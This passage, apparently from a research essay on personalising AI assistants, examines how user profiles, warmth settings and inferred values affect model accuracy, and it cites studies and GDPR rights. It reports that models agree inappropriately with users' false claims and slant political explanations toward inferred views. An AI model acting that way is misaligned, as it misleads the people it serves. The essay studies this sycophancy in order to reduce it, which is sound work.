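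Training itself doesn't explain the errors. When two models were trained on colder versions of the same answers, the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point drop. Telling a model to be warm in the system prompt, which is closer to how a user setting might work, had smaller and less consistent effects. But when users stated false beliefs, the instruction still raised error rates by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another.

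An attribute's definition can also reward agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

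They then trained a small Llama model on 20 such rubrics and on 20 opposite ones. Each rubric that favoured a value produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite, with an average of 39.9 per cent compared with 36.9. For supportiveness the gap was 6 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked these values because they seemed likely to produce the effect, and with 20 randomly chosen values some of the gaps were reversed. The result is therefore a warning about particular definitions. An explicit attribute at least has a definition that someone can read and rewrite, for example by replacing "validate their views" with "acknowledge their feelings".

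### What a user profile does to agreement

An assistant may agree too readily because it knows something about the user, even if nobody has asked it to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages that invite agreement, each from a synthetic user. They put different text before the messages, gave them to 14 models, and counted how often the models failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. Their automated grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92 per cent of a sample.

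| Text before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long conversation about science and coding | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversations, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long conversation about science and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

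All 14 models agreed more when the profile matched the message, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the increase depends on that match.

A study of real users found a similar effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave models a memory profile made from each student's conversations and asked for advice on personal conflicts. A language model judged whether the advice acknowledged any fault by the person asking. With these profiles, overly agreeable advice became more common from Gemini 2.5 Pro (by 45 per cent), Claude Sonnet 4 (33 per cent) and GPT 4.1 Mini (16 per cent). GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, which suggests that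 developers can prevent much of this without giving up profiles.

The contents of a user's profile probably matter as well. *PersistBench* (2026) separates memories of a user's strong beliefs, identity and claimed expertise, any of which can lead a model to echo the user. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds another failure, in which the model confirms a memory it doesn't have. Attribute weights don't directly control any of these. A user could set the weight on agreement to zero, and the model could still defer to them because their profile describes them as a doctor.

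### A user who turns down disagreement

Suppose a user is tired of arguing with software and sets agreement to the maximum. This case shows why the table treats tone and agreement separately. The user can reasonably ask for gentle corrections, or for fewer of them on matters of taste and faith. But if they wrongly say that a medicine is safe with alcohol, the setting shouldn't remove the correction, because it concerns accuracy.

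A single weight on agreement can't make this distinction, which depends on the claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader sorts claims into seven types, including invalid, contested, value-based and unverifiable. A reward model could sort claims similarly and apply the user's agreement weight only to those that nobody can check or that reasonable people dispute. But if it misclassified a contested claim as invalid, the assistant would lecture a user who had asked it not to.

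Leaving out the setting wouldn't stop models from agreeing inappropriately. Without any profile, the 14 models did so in 34.2 per cent of cases when the message signalled that the user didn't want to hear disagreement, and in 14.0 per cent when the user seemed open to it. An explicit limit on agreement would give developers a way to counter this tendency.

Some people have good reasons to want no disagreement. A novelist writing a conspiracy theorist's speech, for example, doesn't need fact-checks between paragraphs. A setting that lasts for one task handles this better than a permanent weight, which would also apply when the novelist later asks a question about tax.

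### A user in crisis who asks for warmth

Users can normally choose how warm a model is, and refusing warmth to a person in distress who asks for it above everything else seems cruel. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, warmth increased errors most when the user's message expressed sadness. The warm models then made 11.9 points more errors than the originals, compared with 6.8 points more on the same questions without any personal context. Anger and happiness had no significant effect.

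These tests added a sentence or two about feelings to factual questions, and nobody was actually in distress. They don't show whether a warm answer helps someone calm down, or whether a cold one makes them stop asking for help. A developer should therefore keep the warmth and protect accuracy separately, for example by checking a warm draft's facts before the user sees it.

Prompt-dependent weights would also allow a stricter accuracy requirement when a message suggests distress. It is less clear which of a user's wishes should count, since someone may want different things during a crisis and a week later. Kirk and colleagues don't claim that personalisation leads to outcomes people would endorse on reflection. Users could settle this in advance by choosing, while calm, how the assistant should respond when they are distressed. A written setting makes this possible, whereas a profile that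 updates from every conversation would give extra influence to the conversations they have while distressed.

### A political value set by inference

A system might infer from a user's questions about schools and churches that they value tradition, and start to favour conservative framings. The user did not choose this change and may never notice it.

Jain and colleagues tested both parts of this with the same 38 students, whose politics ranged from very liberal to very conservative. The students judged that Claude Sonnet 4 had understood their political views at least somewhat accurately in 45 per cent of cases, and GPT 4.1 Mini in 71 per cent. When a model had understood a student's views, its explanations of political topics matched those views more closely, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. There was no such shift when it had misunderstood them. A model that infers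 a user's views therefore either mislabels the user or slants their information without their consent.

Attribute labels can be inferred from very little evidence. Kirk and colleagues cite a system that scores speakers on human values. It counts "I miss my mum" as a sign of benevolence, and making a daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign that the parent values power and conformity. PrefPalette's attributes also include all three values. Li, Sclar and colleagues warn that practitioners may treat such attributes as objective truths about people, even though they are a model's estimates from biased data.

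Someone who asks for answers from a conservative or socialist point of view, by contrast, knows about the slant. Systems should therefore leave value weights at neutral until the user sets them. The provider has to judge what counts as neutral, which is an argument for publishing the default weights so that people outside the company can dispute them.

### Echo chambers and manipulation

Jain and colleagues measured a slant in single answers. An echo chamber also requires that people see such answers repeatedly and that their views narrow as a result. Kirk and colleagues predict this by analogy with social media and recommender systems. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which people searched more selectively when they used language models for political explanations. Neither the analogy nor the study shows that a personalised assistant changes what people believe over months.

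Li, Sclar and colleagues warn that preference models trained on community votes could create echo chambers, because votes record what is popular locally rather than what is good. They also warn that others could use such a model to manipulate people through political messages or targeted advertising. Their experiments don't test either risk, but the second follows quite directly from the purpose of a preference profile. An assistant uses the profile to work out which style a person responds to, and an advertiser could do the same. Hiding the weights from the user doesn't prevent this, since the company can still use them.

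### Minimum weights and bounded ranges

A developer might protect accuracy by giving correctness a minimum weight that users can't lower. This protects less than it appears to. Suppose every attribute is scored from 0 to 1, correctness has weight m, and the other weights add up to 1 − m. An answer that is less correct by an amount ℓ can win only if its advantages elsewhere make up for the loss. Those advantages are worth at most 1 − m, so

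$$m\,\ell<1-m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \ell<\frac{1-m}{m}$$

| Minimum weight on correctness | Largest loss of correctness that other attributes can outweigh |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 (the whole scale) |
| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Even if correctness gets half of the total weight, a completely wrong answer can come close to beating a completely right one. A weight high enough to prevent this gives the user's other preferences very little influence.

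A threshold works better. The system discards every answer that scores below, say, 0.8 for correctness and ranks the rest by the user's weights. In the worked example, the long answer scored 0.9 and the short one 0.7, so the long answer now wins however much the user values brevity. The PrefDisco objective has the same form, but PrefDisco is a benchmark with an answer key, while an assistant has to rely on a correctness detector that can make mistakes. When no answer passes, the system also needs a fallback, such as admitting that it doesn't know. And because reward models can have social biases that aren't captured by any named attribute, a threshold might apply those biases to every user.

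A limited range suits attributes such as warmth, where a moderate setting may be harmless. A developer can change the weight step by step, measure errors at each point and set the limit before errors rise much. An unlabelled profile has no separate warmth setting, so a tester would have to sample many users' profiles and hope to include the dangerous ones. Settings that are safe alone can be harmful together, so tests should include combinations such as high warmth with low directness.

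Named parts can also help developers protect safety. One expert in Wang, Mu and colleagues' mixture mainly handles requests for illegal, harmful or sexually explicit help, and its description fits new prompts unusually well (a correlation of 0.62). A developer could fix that expert's weight so that adapting the router to a user can't reduce it. The benefit is uncertain because the expert was only 3.35 points more accurate on its own prompts than the average expert, and its description doesn't show that it prefers refusals.

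### Asking before inferring, and the right to correct

Asking users what they want avoids secret profiling, but models do it badly. In PrefDisco, models could ask up to five questions but averaged about one and a half. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, their responses fitted the user's preferences worse than a generic response. Asking more questions was associated with a better fit (a correlation of 0.445). Answering questions also takes effort, and Kirk and colleagues point out that this burden may fall most heavily on minorities, whom the defaults serve worst.

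When weights are explicitly labelled, a system can ask users shorter questions and be more open about what their answers will change. If it estimates that a user values tradition, it can show that estimate and ask whether to apply it. A system with unlabelled weights can only show two answers and ask which one the user prefers, and the user can't tell what the system will learn from the choice.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, already gives people some power over profiles of them. They can obtain the personal data that an organisation holds about them (Article 15) and require the organisation to correct inaccurate data (Article 16). Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs or health, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It seems to cover a weight on political outlook inferred from someone's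 chats.

These rights are much easier to use when the weights have names. A user who sees "Values tradition: high" can understand the claim and reject it if it's wrong. If a company answered an access request with a list of 4,096 unlabelled numbers, the user couldn't tell which of them was wrong.

The accuracy of a weight is harder to define, because very different weights can fit the same choices, and people tend to prefer a profile they have edited even when it predicts their choices no better. A company should therefore treat a correction as an instruction and follow it even when it conflicts with the person's past choices. It would also need to correct any saved notes that imply the old value, or that value could return through the prompt.

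Readable weights make a leak worse, since a thief can understand them too. The simplest protection is to infer fewer of them. If a company stores only the style settings a user has chosen, a leak would reveal little about that person's politics or health.
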